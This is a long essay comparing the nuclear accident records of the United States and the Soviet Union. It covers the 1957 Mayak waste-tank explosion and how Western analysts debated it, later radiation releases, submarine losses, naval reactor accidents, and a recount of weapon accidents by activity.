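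An alarm did not always establish that an accident had happened. In 1961 one sounded at the Siberian Chemical Combine, where uranium had collected in the oil of a vacuum pump. The staff left, and when a portable meter didn't confirm an accident, they decided the alarm was false. Three hours later they restarted the equipment, which went critical again and gave an operator about 200 rad. Without that second chain reaction, the first might have remained on record as a false alarm. At a plant in Rhode Island in 1964, two men went in to drain a tank after an accident that killed a colleague. They probably set off another chain reaction when they switched off the stirrer, but nobody recognized it until much later because the alarm from the first accident was still sounding.

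The counts also depend slightly on how accidents are classified. The deadliest accident on the plant list, at Mayak in January 1958, happened to the team doing the plant's new criticality experiments. Three of them unbolted a tank and lifted it to pour out the remaining solution, and their bodies reflected enough neutrons to help start a chain reaction. All three died within a week. The compilers count this as a plant accident because the experiment itself was over. Moving it to the other group would reduce the Soviet lead in plant accidents to 11 to 7.

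The list covers factories and laboratories, so its numbers do not transfer directly to weapons. In 1989 the American compilers knew of none of the 12 Soviet plant accidents, but such accidents are unusually easy to hide. None of the 22 on the joint list damaged equipment, and only one left measurable contamination outside the plant. The closest match among weapon accidents would be a mishap inside a guarded depot, not a silo explosion or a sinking.

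No accident in an American or Russian processing plant appears to have come to light since the 2000 edition, which runs up to the September 1999 accident at Tokai-mura in Japan. In 2007, Japanese power companies admitted that control rods had slipped and a shut-down reactor had gone critical at Fukushima in 1978 and again at Shika in June 1999. The joint list would have excluded both cases because they involved large power reactors, but the companies had kept them secret for 28 and 8 years in a country with a free press and a nuclear regulator.

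## Accidents that left evidence outside the archives

In September 1957 a tank of radioactive waste exploded at the Mayak plant in the Urals, where seven of the criticality accidents on the joint list also took place. The explosion contaminated a strip of countryside about 300 kilometers long. The Soviet government didn't admit it until 1989. Foreigners had worked out long before then that some kind of accident had happened, though they argued for years about what it was.

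### The explosion at Mayak

The Mayak plutonium plant dissolved used reactor fuel to extract the plutonium and stored the highly radioactive liquid left over in steel tanks inside concrete vaults. The waste gave off heat as it decayed, so the tanks needed constant water cooling. The blog post *Soviet nuclear disasters* quotes a 2017 study by Akleyev and colleagues on what went wrong. Each full tank held 70 to 80 tons of waste, mostly nitrate salts. The temperature control on tank 14 failed, the water in the waste boiled away, and the dry salts heated to about 350°C. The tank blew up at 4:20 p.m. on September 29 in a chemical explosion, not a nuclear one. James Mahaffey, whose popular history the post also quotes, writes that a cooling pipe had broken in 1956 and that the engineers had turned off the water instead of digging up the tank to repair it.

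The tank contained about 740 petabecquerels (PBq) of radioactivity. A petabecquerel is a million billion atomic decays per second. About 90 percent fell within five kilometers, and the wind carried the other 74 PBq to the north-northeast. Published figures for the release differ tenfold because some include everything in the tank. *Dose estimates and their uncertainties for use in epidemiological studies* (Shishkina, Napier and colleagues, 2023) uses 74 PBq, while *Electron paramagnetic resonance measurements of absorbed dose in teeth* gives 740 PBq as the release into the atmosphere.

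People in the region saw strange blue and violet colors in the sky, which the local press suggested were polar lights. Officials then ordered farmers to slaughter their animals and bury their crops. According to Johnston's Archive's *Database of radiological incidents and related events*, the authorities evacuated about 600 people within ten days and about 10,000 within eighteen months, and in 1958 they closed 1,060 square kilometers to farming. Russian reports cited in the database put the highest dose at 52 rem and mention no acute radiation injuries. The study of teeth estimates a higher dose for the worst-hit villages, equivalent to roughly 65 to 130 rem. Radiation sickness can begin within that range, so the claim of no acute injuries is somewhat doubtful. The long-term toll seems to have been small. Akleyev and colleagues attribute 27 of 1,426 later cancers in the exposed population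 to the accident.

### What the CIA heard

Rumors reached the West within months. In April 1958 a Copenhagen newspaper reported a "catastrophic accident" in Soviet weapon tests, and in 1959 an Austrian paper described one at an atomic plant, as Soran and Stillman (1982) recount in *An Analysis of the Alleged Kyshtym Disaster*. (Kyshtym is the nearest town that Soviet maps showed.)

The CIA was collecting similar stories. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American civil reactors, later included some of the agency's reports in its *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request*. The earliest is from May 23, 1958, almost eight months after the explosion. Soviet staff and visitors at the Brussels world's fair had independently told the agency's sources about an accidental atomic explosion in Chelyabinsk province that spring. Many people were rumored to have died, but the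 generally accepted number was several score.

A more specific report, from March 1959, described what followed an accident at a plant near Kasli in the winter of 1957. All the shops selling milk, meat and other food in Kamensk-Uralskiy closed. New supplies arrived two days later, and officials sold them straight from the trucks to long queues. A few leading citizens angered everyone else by wearing small radiation counters that ordinary people could not get. Kamensk-Uralskiy lies northeast of Mayak, in the direction the cloud took.

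In August 1959 another source said that contaminated soil had forced the authorities to resettle several communities. A report from February 1961 described health inspectors checking peasants' food at the entrance to the Chelyabinsk market, and villages the authorities had burned down after letting people leave with only the clothes they wore. Its source had heard that an explosion wrecked part of the plant in March 1958, but he couldn't say whether the explosion was nuclear or chemical.

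These witnesses got the region and the evacuations right, but their dates range from the winter of 1957 to May 1961. Some may have been describing other events. The February 1961 source also said that the Techa River had become highly radioactive by 1954, which was true but unrelated to the tank. An analyst with only these reports could reasonably conclude that there had been either one large accident or several smaller ones.

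### Medvedev's article and the search in the wrong place

In November 1976 Zhores Medvedev, a Soviet geneticist living in exile in London, described the accident almost in passing in *New Scientist*. In *Two decades of dissidence*, Medvedev (1976) explained how Soviet scientists had turned against Nikita Khrushchev and mentioned the disaster as one cause. He assumed that Western experts already knew about it, but they did not, and the chairman of Britain's Atomic Energy Authority dismissed the story as rubbish.

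Medvedev was right that stored nuclear waste had exploded and contaminated a large area, but he got most of the details wrong. He dated the explosion to 1958, placed it near the town of Blagoveshchensk on the other side of the Urals, and blamed nuclear reactions in shallow burial pits. He also wrote that hundreds had died. He correctly rejected the official story that Marshal Nedelin had died in a plane crash. Nedelin was killed in a 1960 missile explosion, but Medvedev thought the missile was a rocket bound for the Moon.

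In December 1976 CIA photo analysts looked for a nuclear waste burial ground near Blagoveshchensk, the town Medvedev had mistakenly named, and found none. Two months later an intelligence official at the federal energy research agency reported that it knew of no Soviet atomic installation there either. He allowed that Medvedev might have the location wrong and mentioned several vague, rumor-like reports of an accident elsewhere in the Urals. Someone who checked only Blagoveshchensk would have had good reason to reject a story that was basically true.

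Richard Pollock of Critical Mass, an American group critical of nuclear power, then made a FOIA request. On November 11, 1977, the CIA sent him three news items and 11 redacted agency papers, and withheld 15 other items. NZPA's *C.I.A. accused of hiding news of Soviet N-disaster*, a wire report from that month, carried the group's charge that the agency had kept the accident secret for nearly twenty years.

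The wire report also quotes a CIA paper from March 1977 about a traveler who crossed an empty zone about 100 kilometers from Sverdlovsk, where only the chimneys of destroyed houses remained. Lev Tumerman, a Soviet scientist who had emigrated to Israel, had already published a letter describing his own drive through the zone in nearly the same words. The CIA paper may just repeat his account, so it may not add a second witness in support of Medvedev.

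### What the ecology papers gave away

Medvedev then looked for proof in Soviet scientific journals, where ecologists had published many studies of radioactive lakes, plants and animals without explaining how the sites became radioactive. The species in the papers pointed to the southern Urals.

Stanley Auerbach and his colleagues at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee repeated the exercise after Medvedev visited them. They used accounts from former Soviet citizens, the CIA papers released to Critical Mass and at least 115 Soviet articles. Auerbach presented the results to the American regulators in May 1979, and a transcript is in the NRC's *Another Perspective of the 1958 Soviet Nuclear Accident* (1979). When a commissioner asked whether he had also seen intelligence files, Auerbach said that was a very difficult question to answer.

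Soviet researchers could have contaminated a test plot on purpose, so Auerbach had to show that the affected area was too big for that. One study covered 21 contaminated deer. Deer range widely, and the 21 were presumably a sample from a larger herd, so the land must have been extensive. Three contaminated lakes ranged from about 4.5 to 20 square kilometers. Some soil held up to 3.4 millicuries of strontium-90 per square meter, close to a level that would poison plants and animals. Auerbach didn't think anyone would have deliberately applied so much to so large an area.

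The mixture of isotopes also gave evidence about the cause. Fission produces roughly equal radioactivity from strontium-90 and cesium-137, but the Soviet papers reported over a hundred times as much strontium as cesium. Auerbach thought this ratio ruled out the old burial ground that Medvedev had described.

Trabalka, Eyman and Auerbach set out their full case in *Analysis of the 1957-58 Soviet Nuclear Accident* (1979) and published a shorter version in *Science* in July 1980. They concluded that there had been a major airborne release within 50 kilometers of Kasli in the winter of 1957–58, as The Christian Science Monitor reported in *USSR nuclear accident 'confirmed'*. In *Science*, they suggested that the source was processed waste one to two years old and that the plant had been separating cesium from it. Akleyev and colleagues support both suggestions, reporting that the waste was about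 a year old and that Mayak had extracted the cesium. The Oak Ridge team reached its conclusions more than twenty years after the explosion, without any secret Soviet documents.

### Why Los Alamos got it wrong

In 1979 four specialists at Los Alamos published a skeptical paper in *Science*. Their lead author was William Stratton, whose list of criticality accidents also included no Soviet plant. They considered a steam explosion in a waste tank "most improbable", because engineers can calculate the heat from the waste and design reliable cooling. They suggested that the contamination had come from bomb tests at Novaya Zemlya, more than a thousand miles to the north. They also found it hard to believe that such an event could go more than twenty years without more than one person discussing it in detail. This argument relied on the lack of other accounts, but the CIA's reports from several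 sources had been public for two years.

Soran and Stillman wrote the laboratory's 1982 report at the Energy Department's request. They accepted that a contaminated zone existed but rejected a waste accident as its cause. They assumed that Mayak resembled Hanford, the American plutonium works, and filled in the rest from old and new maps, weather records, a biography of the physicist Igor Kurchatov, Tumerman's letters and accounts by unnamed people who knew the area.

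They described a history of routine pollution. In their account, Mayak had released contaminated cooling water into the Techa, a river with about a thousandth of the flow of the Columbia at Hanford. Acid fumes from a 150-meter chimney had killed trees and grass up to 20 kilometers away. Liquid waste had perhaps gone into a lake bed, and wind could have spread the dried waste as dust. Officials had burned the villages because they couldn't explain to farmers why clear river water was dangerous.

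The pollution Soran and Stillman identified was real, but they used it to explain away the explosion. *Overview of Dose Assessment Developments and the Health of Riverside Residents* confirms that Mayak released over 100 PBq into the Techa between 1949 and 1956, more than the explosion released into the wind. Dust also blew off the dried bed of Karachay, a waste lake, in 1967, but it carried only about 0.2 PBq.

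Their reasoning went wrong over the storage tanks, which Mayak had, as Hanford did. They knew that Hanford kept its most dangerous waste in underground steel tanks, but they abandoned the comparison at that point and assumed that the Soviets had carelessly poured theirs into an open pond. They described a plausible explosion of ammonium nitrate and a solvent in the pond's dried mud, which was close to the real chemistry but in the wrong place.

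Two facts available in 1982 are hard to reconcile with the report's account. Kamensk-Uralskiy lies upstream of where the Techa's water enters the Iset River, so polluted river water could not have closed the town's food shops. The missing cesium was the best physical clue anyone had, and the report offers no explanation for it.

*Soviet nuclear disasters* blames the American errors on an assumption that Soviet managers would run a waste store safely. That explanation fits Stratton's paper well, but Soran and Stillman assumed the opposite and blamed Soviet recklessness for nearly everything. A better explanation for both is that American specialists did not believe stored waste could explode. In January 1978, the Energy Department had told Congress that it could not conceive of a credible accident of that kind.

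The Soviet government acknowledged the explosion in 1989, and that summer the International Atomic Energy Agency circulated a Soviet technical report on it. The date of the explosion, the tank involved and the failure of its cooling then became public. Later research on the exposed population provided the radiation doses.

### Why the CIA published no account

In its 1977 letter, the CIA withheld the 15 documents on the legal grounds that they were classified or would reveal intelligence sources and methods, and that releasing one of them would also invade someone's privacy. The concern about sources is believable because some of the informants may still have had relatives in the Soviet Union.

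A later document records a different motive. In the autumn of 1978, an advisory panel suggested that the CIA publish an unclassified account to correct exaggerated press stories. The CIA's *The Kyshtym Nuclear Accident* (1978), a memo to the agency's director dated October 20, advised against it, warning that the agency might "get caught in the middle" of the "intense debate" in the United States over nuclear power and waste storage. It also noted that nobody was pressing the agency to publish.

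Thomas Rabl alleged on the Environment & Society Portal in 2012 that the CIA had a clear picture of the accident by 1960, and that the documents stayed secret to protect the young nuclear industry and prevent questions about Hanford. The 1978 memo shows that domestic nuclear politics influenced the agency, but it doesn't show a plan to protect the industry, and it can't show why officials kept quiet in 1960. It also casts doubt on Rabl's claim that the CIA had a clear picture, because it describes the event as a reactor accident and calls a waste explosion "scientifically incredible". If the CIA had published this account in 1978, it would probably have misled the public about the cause.

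In December 1949, operators at Hanford deliberately released a large amount of radioactive iodine in a test. The U.S. government did not disclose the release until 1986, a longer delay than for the Mayak explosion.

### Ruthenium in 2017 and the Nyonoksa explosion in 2019

No foreign laboratory is known to have identified the 1957 cloud as it passed. Most of the debris fell close to the plant, the rest blew away from Europe, and the air already contained a lot of fallout from bomb tests. Atmospheric testing has since stopped, and European countries expanded their monitoring networks after Chernobyl.

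In late September and October 2017, these networks detected ruthenium-106, a fission product with a half-life of about a year, over much of Europe. *Non-natural ruthenium isotope ratios of the undeclared 2017 atmospheric release* puts the release at about 250 terabecquerels, roughly one three-hundredth of what the wind carried away from Mayak in 1957. The near absence of other isotopes pointed to a plant that reprocesses reactor fuel, since a damaged reactor would have released a mixture. Wind calculations traced the release to the southern Urals, where Mayak still operates. Russia's weather service measured unusually high ruthenium at stations in the region, but Russian officials denied that Mayak was responsible. A Russian commission suggested that the ruthenium might have come from a satellite burning up in the atmosphere. By 2020 no country had accepted responsibility.

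There is strong evidence for the region where the accident happened, but much less for its cause. Some European scientists suspect that Mayak was processing unusually fresh fuel to make a radioactive source for an Italian physics experiment, but only the plant's records could settle whether it was.

On August 8, 2019, an explosion at a navy test range near Nyonoksa, on the White Sea, killed five employees of Rosatom, the state nuclear corporation. The Defense Ministry at first said that a liquid-fueled engine had blown up, two people had died and radiation was normal. Officials in the nearby city of Severodvinsk reported a brief rise in radiation, then removed the notice from the city's website. The weather service later reported a peak of 1.78 microsieverts per hour, about 16 times the usual level. It also found short-lived isotopes of strontium, barium and lanthanum. These come from very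 recent fission, which suggests a reactor, but Rosatom had mentioned only an "isotope power source".

Stations in the international network that monitors for nuclear tests recorded the explosion, and several of the network's Russian stations stopped sending radiation data over the next few days. In October an American diplomat told a United Nations committee that a chain reaction had occurred while a crew was recovering a nuclear-powered cruise missile from the sea. The Russian government did not confirm this.

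In both cases outsiders knew within days or weeks that something had happened, whereas after 1957 there were months of rumor and decades of argument. Officials could no longer keep the event out of the record by denying it, but their denials could still leave its cause in dispute.

### Submarines that did not come back

A lost submarine leaves no radioactive cloud, but the families of its roughly one hundred crew know the men are missing. The other side's underwater microphones may have picked up the hull collapsing, and satellite images can show how many submarines are in port. The disclosure probability for sinkings is therefore probably close to one for both countries, and the lists can be compared without much help from the archives.

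The table gives the losses of nuclear-powered or nuclear-armed submarines. The Soviet weapon figures are mostly outside estimates.

| Submarine | Date | Deaths | Nuclear weapons aboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| USS *Thresher* | April 10, 1963 | 129 | None, according to the US Navy |
| USS *Scorpion* | May 22, 1968 | 99 | Two torpedoes |
| K-129 (diesel-electric) | March 1968 | 98 | Three missiles, probably two torpedoes |
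| K-8 | April 12, 1970 | 52 | Torpedoes, possibly four |
| K-429 (later raised) | June 24, 1983 | 16 | Some, number unclear |
| K-219 | October 6, 1986 | 4 | 15 or 16 missiles, probably two torpedoes |
| K-278 *Komsomolets* | April 7, 1989 | 42 | Two torpedoes |
| K-141 *Kursk* | August 12, 2000 | 118 | None, according to Russia |
| K-159 (under tow for scrapping) | August 30, 2003 | 9 | None |

Podvig takes his count of three lost Soviet submarines and 25 weapons from a 2010 report on fissile materials. The table has four that stayed on the bottom with weapons aboard: K-129, K-8, K-219 and *Komsomolets*. He doesn't name his three, but two combinations add up to 25. One is five weapons on K-129, 18 on K-219 and two on *Komsomolets*, which would leave out K-8. The other is five on K-129, four on K-8 and 16 missiles on K-219, which would leave out *Komsomolets*. A fuller count would be four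 submarines and nearly 30 weapons, with each missile counted once. The differences between the lists concern what was aboard well-known wrecks and don't suggest a hidden sinking.

The American record has a similar gap. The official list of 32 accidents includes one in the Atlantic in the spring of 1968, with the details still classified. This entry almost certainly refers to the loss of the submarine *Scorpion*. The Navy announced the loss within days, but the list doesn't name the boat.

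American secrecy helped keep the loss of the Soviet submarine K-129 from the public, as it had with the accident at Mayak. The Soviet navy searched the Pacific for the submarine and didn't find it. American analysts noticed the search and located the wreck from sound recordings, and in 1974 the CIA raised part of it with a ship called the *Glomar Explorer*. Moscow had never announced the loss, and Washington kept it secret until newspapers exposed the operation in 1975. When a reporter then made a FOIA request about the CIA's efforts to stop the story, the agency answered that it could neither confirm nor deny having any records. Lawyers still call this a "Glomar response".

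K-429 sank in shallow water near its own base, so it should have been easier to hide. But American newspapers were reporting a sinking off Kamchatka by August 1983, citing intelligence officials, although popular accounts date its disclosure to the 1990s. The Soviet side of the story, including the unprepared crew and the weapons aboard, came out later.

### Losses compared with exposure

By the end of 1991 the United States had built about 170 nuclear-powered submarines and lost two, or 1.2 percent. The Soviet Union had built about 240 and permanently lost three (K-8, K-219 and *Komsomolets*), or about 1.3 percent. Counting K-429, which sank but was recovered, raises the Soviet figure to 1.7 percent. By this rough measure the two navies did about equally badly, and more men died on the two American submarines than on the four Soviet ones.

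Both American losses, though, came before 1969, while Soviet and Russian submarines went on sinking for decades. After the *Thresher* sank, the Navy started a strict inspection program for hulls and seawater systems, and no submarine certified under it has been lost.

Sinkings could also be compared per patrol. American ballistic missile submarines had made about 3,000 patrols by the early 1990s without a sinking, while the Soviet navy lost two missile submarines, K-129 and K-219. If both navies had made the same number of patrols at the same risk, there would still have been a one-in-four chance that both losses were Soviet. The two sinkings are therefore weak evidence that the risks differed, although they would be stronger evidence if the Soviets made fewer patrols.

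### Reactor accidents in port

The two navies differ far more in their reactor accidents. These are some of the worst Soviet cases.

| Submarine | Date and place | What happened | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-19 | July 1961, North Atlantic | A reactor lost its cooling and the crew improvised a repair | Eight within weeks |
| K-11 | February 1965, Severodvinsk | Chain reactions started during refueling | None confirmed |
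| K-27 | May 1968, Barents Sea | Fuel overheated in a reactor cooled by liquid metal | Nine, by most accounts |
| K-320 | January 1970, shipyard in Gorky | A reactor started up by accident during construction | Accounts differ |
| K-431 | August 1985, Chazhma Bay | A chain reaction and explosion during refueling | Ten |

The US Navy has not acknowledged any accident in which a submarine's reactor core melted or radiation killed a sailor. It has had smaller accidents, such as a 1973 leak of radioactive cooling water inside the USS *Guardfish*, after which the Navy sent several of the crew to hospital for monitoring.

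According to published totals, each navy had accumulated very roughly 6,000 reactor-years (one reactor running for one year) by the mid-2010s. Five serious Soviet accidents works out to a little under one per thousand reactor-years, and the true rate was higher because the table is incomplete. If the two navies had faced equal risks, the chance of all five accidents being Soviet would be about 3 percent. Unlike the comparison of sinkings, this one depends on disclosure, and it would be misleading if the Americans had hidden similar accidents.

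Such accidents are easier to hide in port than at sea. The submarine is still at the dock the next day, so a satellite photograph may show nothing unusual. There may be only a dozen victims, and a military hospital can treat them inside a closed town. The release may not travel far. At Chazhma Bay the fuel had barely been used, so it contained few long-lived fission products, and most of the debris fell on the shipyard, the nearby peninsula and the water. The public learned of the explosion only in the early 1990s. Survivors of the K-320 accident have said they had to sign a promise to keep silent for 25 years. Much of what outsiders know about these cases comes from accounts by former naval officers, including the report for which prosecutors tried Nikitin.

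The United States also classifies most technical information about its naval reactors, and a minor accident at an American dock could well be unknown. A fatal one would have been harder to conceal because the Navy publishes yearly totals of its workers' radiation doses, private shipyards with civilian employees refueled many of its reactors, and a sailor's widow could have gone to court.

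## How each country handled its weapons and what that predicts

Both navies kept nuclear weapons at sea all year. In the air, American bombers carried hydrogen bombs every day for much of the 1960s, while Soviet bombers apparently never carried live weapons outside nuclear tests. If this difference explains why the American accident record is longer, removing the aircraft accidents should close most of the gap.

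### American weapons in the air

The Strategic Air Command kept some of its bombers ready to leave within minutes so that they could survive a surprise attack. Air Force Global Strike Command, which runs the bomber force today, dates this practice to October 1957. That year the Strategic Air Command had 1,362 B-47s and 380 B-52s, a fifth of them on alert, according to American Heritage. By July 1961 about half were on ground alert, according to the Center for Defense Information. These alert bombers stood near the runways with their nuclear weapons loaded.

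Tests of airborne alert began in 1958. A regular program, Chrome Dome, started in November 1961, although Air Force Global Strike Command says tight budgets kept the flights from becoming fully operational until the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. Twelve B-52s took off each day, eight on a northern route and four on a southern one. Each flew for about 24 hours, so roughly a dozen were always in the air. The Center for Defense Information puts the number at 50 to 70, which fits the Cuban crisis better than an ordinary day. After the Palomares crash, the Air Force cut the flights to about four a day. At those rates, the program made somewhat more than 20,000 routine flights before it ended in January 1968.

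Other weapons were in the air because the United States was moving them. In July 1950 President Truman approved storing the non-nuclear parts of bombs in England, and in December he approved keeping some on an aircraft carrier in the Mediterranean. Bombers often carried weapons to overseas bases, and C-124 transport planes carried others. In July 1957 a C-124 taking three bombs to Europe lost power in two engines. To stay airborne, its crew pushed two of the bombs into the Atlantic, where they were never found.

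### Palomares and Thule

On January 17, 1966, a B-52 was returning from the southern route to its base at Goldsboro, North Carolina. As the bomber tried to refuel over the Spanish coast, the tanker's boom apparently struck it and tore it open along the spine. All four men in the tanker died, as did three of the seven in the bomber. The high explosive in two of the four hydrogen bombs went off when they hit the ground near the village of Palomares, scattering plutonium. A third bomb came down on land without exploding, and the Navy recovered the fourth from the sea on April 7. The United States shipped home about 1,400 tons of contaminated soil and vegetation. The Air Force reviewed its contamination records again in 2001 and still concluded that exposure had been minimal, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Perils of Chrome Dome*.

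Two years later, on January 21, 1968, a fire broke out in the cabin of a B-52 near Thule, Greenland. Six of the seven crew members survived by bailing out. The bomber hit the sea ice about seven miles from the runway, and the crash and fire destroyed all four of its bombs. Workers spent four months removing 237,000 cubic feet of contaminated ice, snow and water. Denmark, which governs Greenland, officially barred nuclear weapons from its territory, so the crash was a political embarrassment. The Department of Defense's *Narrative Summaries of Accidents Involving U.S. Nuclear Weapons 1950-1980* gives these two accidents as one reason for ending airborne alert, along with the program's cost and the arrival of reliable land-based missiles.

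Two crashes in somewhat over 20,000 flights is about one per 11,000. Any single flight was fairly safe, but at twelve flights a day the Air Force was likely to lose an armed bomber every few years.

Airborne alert gets too much of the blame for the American record. It accounts for Goldsboro, Palomares, Thule and probably a 1961 crash near Yuba City, California, but most of the other aircraft accidents on the official list happened while crews were moving weapons or practicing for war. In six cases the aircraft never took off. A country that followed American practice without airborne alert could still have had more than twenty accidents.

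### Soviet storage and transport

Soviet practice differed in a more basic way, because the 12th Main Directorate kept most weapons in its depots, away from the aircraft and missiles that would deliver them. According to Podvig, Soviet bombers stood neither ground nor airborne alert. A bomber that crashed in peacetime was therefore not carrying nuclear weapons.

Podvig traces this arrangement to Soviet planners' assumption that a long crisis or a conventional war would precede a nuclear war, leaving time to bring weapons out of storage. The American command planned for an attack with almost no warning, which made stored bombs look useless.

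Missiles in silos had to carry warheads, so Soviet units reduced the risk by attaching the warhead last, after lowering the missile into the silo and fueling it. The UR-100's liquid propellants ignited on contact with each other, which made fueling one of the most dangerous steps, so the warhead was kept elsewhere until fueling was done. When some UR-100s reached the end of their service life in the 1970s, engineers removed the warheads but left the missiles in their silos to see how long they would last.

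These habits may have developed partly in response to the two UR-100 explosions in 1967. *Early accidents with ICBMs* (Russian Nuclear Forces Project, 2008) reports that deployed missiles apparently had no further serious accidents after the rocket forces introduced their monitoring system.

The directorate moved most weapons between depots by rail. The best-known exception was in 1962, when ships carried roughly 160 warheads to Cuba and later took them home. Around 1990, as the Soviet Union was collapsing, the directorate brought back thousands of shorter-range weapons from Eastern Europe and the other Soviet republics. Podvig finds it remarkable that this withdrawal apparently happened without an accident, and mostly before any Western help arrived.

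Trains can derail, but a derailment is usually less violent than a plane crash. The Center for Defense Information reprints accounts of two American derailments, one in New York State in 1958 and one in Georgia in 1962. The New York train was carrying what the Atomic Energy Commission called "classified material", and the Georgia train was carrying nuclear weapon components. The Georgia derailment injured three couriers, but neither cargo was damaged, and neither accident is on the official list.

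The Soviet practice of keeping warheads separate did not extend to the navy. Sailors loaded and unloaded missiles and torpedoes with the nuclear warheads attached, as Podvig wrote in his 2014 column. Most Soviet submarine missiles also used liquid fuel, which could leak and burn, while the American ones used solid fuel. These practices alone would suggest almost no Soviet aircraft accidents with nuclear weapons, and at least as much trouble at sea as the Americans had.

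### The 32 American accidents by activity

The official list sorts fairly easily by what was happening at the time.

| Activity | Accidents | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 27 | 21 with bombers, three with C-124 transports, one with a fighter, two with Navy aircraft |
| Missiles on land | 3 | BOMARC, New Jersey, 1960; Minuteman, South Dakota, 1964; Titan II, Arkansas, 1980 |
| Storage | 1 | Explosion at Medina, Texas, 1963 |
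| Ships and submarines | 1 | The unexplained Atlantic entry for spring 1968, almost certainly the *Scorpion* |

Air & Space Forces Magazine counts 25 accidents with Air Force planes. Adding the two with Navy planes gives 27, which matches this table. The other five accidents in the table did not involve aircraft.

Two of the 27 aircraft accidents could reasonably go in other rows. At Lakenheath in 1956, a bomber carrying no weapons endangered bombs in a storage bunker. In December 1965, an A-4 attack plane with a nuclear bomb rolled off the elevator of an aircraft carrier in the Pacific and sank with its pilot. Counting the first as a storage accident and the second as a ship accident would put seven accidents outside the aircraft row. The table keeps both under aircraft because neither could have happened without a plane near nuclear weapons.

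### Counting Soviet accidents the same way

The Department of Defense definition mainly covers the burning, explosion or loss of a weapon or its radioactive parts, radioactive contamination, and any actual or implied public hazard. Applying the definition to both countries means adding American accidents that fit it but are missing from the official list. The count below runs from 1950 to the end of the Soviet Union in 1991 and leaves out aircraft accidents, nuclear tests and reactor accidents for both countries.

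| American event | Counted? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| BOMARC fire, 1960 | Yes | The warhead burned |
| Medina explosion, 1963 | Yes | Weapon components exploded |
| Minuteman accident, 1964 | Yes | The warhead fell about 75 feet, and the official researchers accepted the case |
| *Scorpion*, 1968 | Yes | Two nuclear torpedoes sank with the submarine |
| Titan II explosion, 1980 | Yes | The blast threw the warhead out of the silo |
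| Demolition charge fire, between 1957 and 1967 | Yes | The weapon's explosives burned, though the official list omits the case |
| Lakenheath, 1956, and the A-4 in the Pacific, 1965 | No | Aircraft accidents |
| Four Thor launch failures, Johnston Island, 1962 | No | Nuclear tests |
| Titan I retrorocket, Moses Lake, 1963 | No | No damage to the missile or warhead |
| USS *Thresher*, 1963 | No | No nuclear weapons aboard, according to the Navy |
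| Four Atlas F missile accidents, 1963–64 | No | Probably no warheads attached |
| Titan II silo fire, Searcy, Arkansas, 1965 | No | It killed 53 workers, but the warhead was elsewhere |
| Terrier warhead, USS *Luce*, 1966 | No | Only a dent |
| Two derailments and a truck fire, 1958–62 | No | No reported damage to weapon parts and no contamination |

| Soviet event | Counted? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
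| UR-100 explosion near Krasnoyarsk, 1967 | Yes | An armed missile exploded |
| UR-100 explosion near Perm, 1967 | Yes | An armed missile exploded |
| K-129, 1968 | Yes | Nuclear weapons sank with the submarine |
| K-8, 1970 | Yes | Nuclear torpedoes sank with the submarine |
| Missile fire at Vilyuchinsk, 1977 | Yes | The blast threw the warhead into the bay, much as at Damascus |
| K-429, 1983 | Yes | It sank with nuclear weapons aboard, though the navy later raised it |
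| K-219, 1986 | Yes | Nuclear missiles sank with the submarine |
| *Komsomolets*, 1989 | Yes | Two nuclear torpedoes sank with the submarine |
| Aborted bomb test, 1955 | No | A test flight on which nothing broke |
| R-16 explosion at Baikonur, 1960 | No | A development missile without a nuclear warhead |
| K-19, 1961, and other reactor accidents | No | The American list excludes reactor accidents |
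| Warhead reportedly lost from K-171, 1977 | No | Probably the Vilyuchinsk fire under another name |
| Submarine fires in port | No | No known damage to a weapon, and often no sign that weapons were aboard |
| Two undocumented loading accidents | No | No written account, and the weapons may not have been nuclear |
| *Yekaterinburg* fire, 2011 | No | After the Soviet period, with the warheads unconfirmed |

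The result is six American accidents and eight Soviet ones. Stopping at 1980, when the official American list ends, gives six and five.

Several of these cases could be decided differently. Maggelet and Oskins object that the official list leaves out the Thor failures, at least two of which the Defense Department announced at the time. Those failures destroyed real warheads, so someone concerned with contamination would include them. The four Atlas cases come from the AAFM Newsletter, a publication for missile veterans, which calls them all serious. The Atomic Archive's *Broken Arrows* page reports that the 1961 reactor leak on K-19 contaminated its missiles, which arguably meets the definition. K-429 and Vilyuchinsk are the weakest Soviet entries because the navy recovered the weapons. Depending on these choices, the American count could range from six to fourteen and the Soviet count from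 six to nine.

Even 14 to 6 would be a much smaller lead than the original 32 to 8. On the main count, the American surplus in serious weapon accidents consists entirely of aircraft accidents, to which the Soviet Union seems to have had almost no exposure. For processing plants, by contrast, the whole apparent American excess came from reporting bias.

It does not follow that the two countries were equally safe on the ground and at sea. The American six are close to a full count of serious cases, while the Soviet eight are only those that became public. If outsiders know of half the Soviet cases, the real number was 16. The types also differ:

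| Type | American | Soviet |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles on land | 3 | 2 |
| Storage and transport | 2 | 0 |
| Submarines and their missiles | 1 | 6 |

The Soviet zero is for depots and trains, where an accident would have been easiest to hide.

### Was Moscow more careful?

Podvig wrote on his Russian Nuclear Forces Project blog in February 2026 that accidents with Soviet and Russian weapons were "fairly rare", as far as anyone knows. He again gave the lack of armed bomber flights as the main reason. In 2014 he had gone further and written that Moscow took weapon safety quite seriously, "probably more so than did the United States".

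Storing bombs in depots almost certainly made accidents involving nuclear-armed Soviet bombers less likely, though safety may have been only a side benefit. Soviet planners kept the bombs there partly because they expected to have time to fetch them and partly because the leadership wanted tight control.

The evidence from land-based missiles is more mixed. Podvig contrasts the Soviet decision to take warheads off old UR-100s with the American decision to keep the aging Titan II armed. But the Titan II at Damascus exploded because a falling socket pierced its tank, and a new missile would probably have leaked too. The Searcy fire does support his general point, since it killed far more people than the Damascus explosion but was only an industrial accident because the warhead was elsewhere. Two armed UR-100s exploded in the Soviet crews' first year or so with the missile, and at least 13 men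 died. That is not obviously a better record than the American one, although the Soviet crews seem to have improved afterward.

His explanation mostly fails at sea, as he admits, calling the naval record "considerably less stellar". However careful the 12th Main Directorate was in its depots, that did not make a submarine's missile tubes less likely to leak.

### Do industrial accidents predict weapon accidents?

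In his interview with Drollette, Schlosser bet that the Soviet Union had a number of Broken Arrows. Taken literally, that claim is correct, since eight known cases meet the American definition. But he was also speculating about accidents nobody has heard of, using the industrial accident rate as a proxy. He reasoned, without giving figures, that a country that struggles with complex technology in its factories will struggle with nuclear weapons too.

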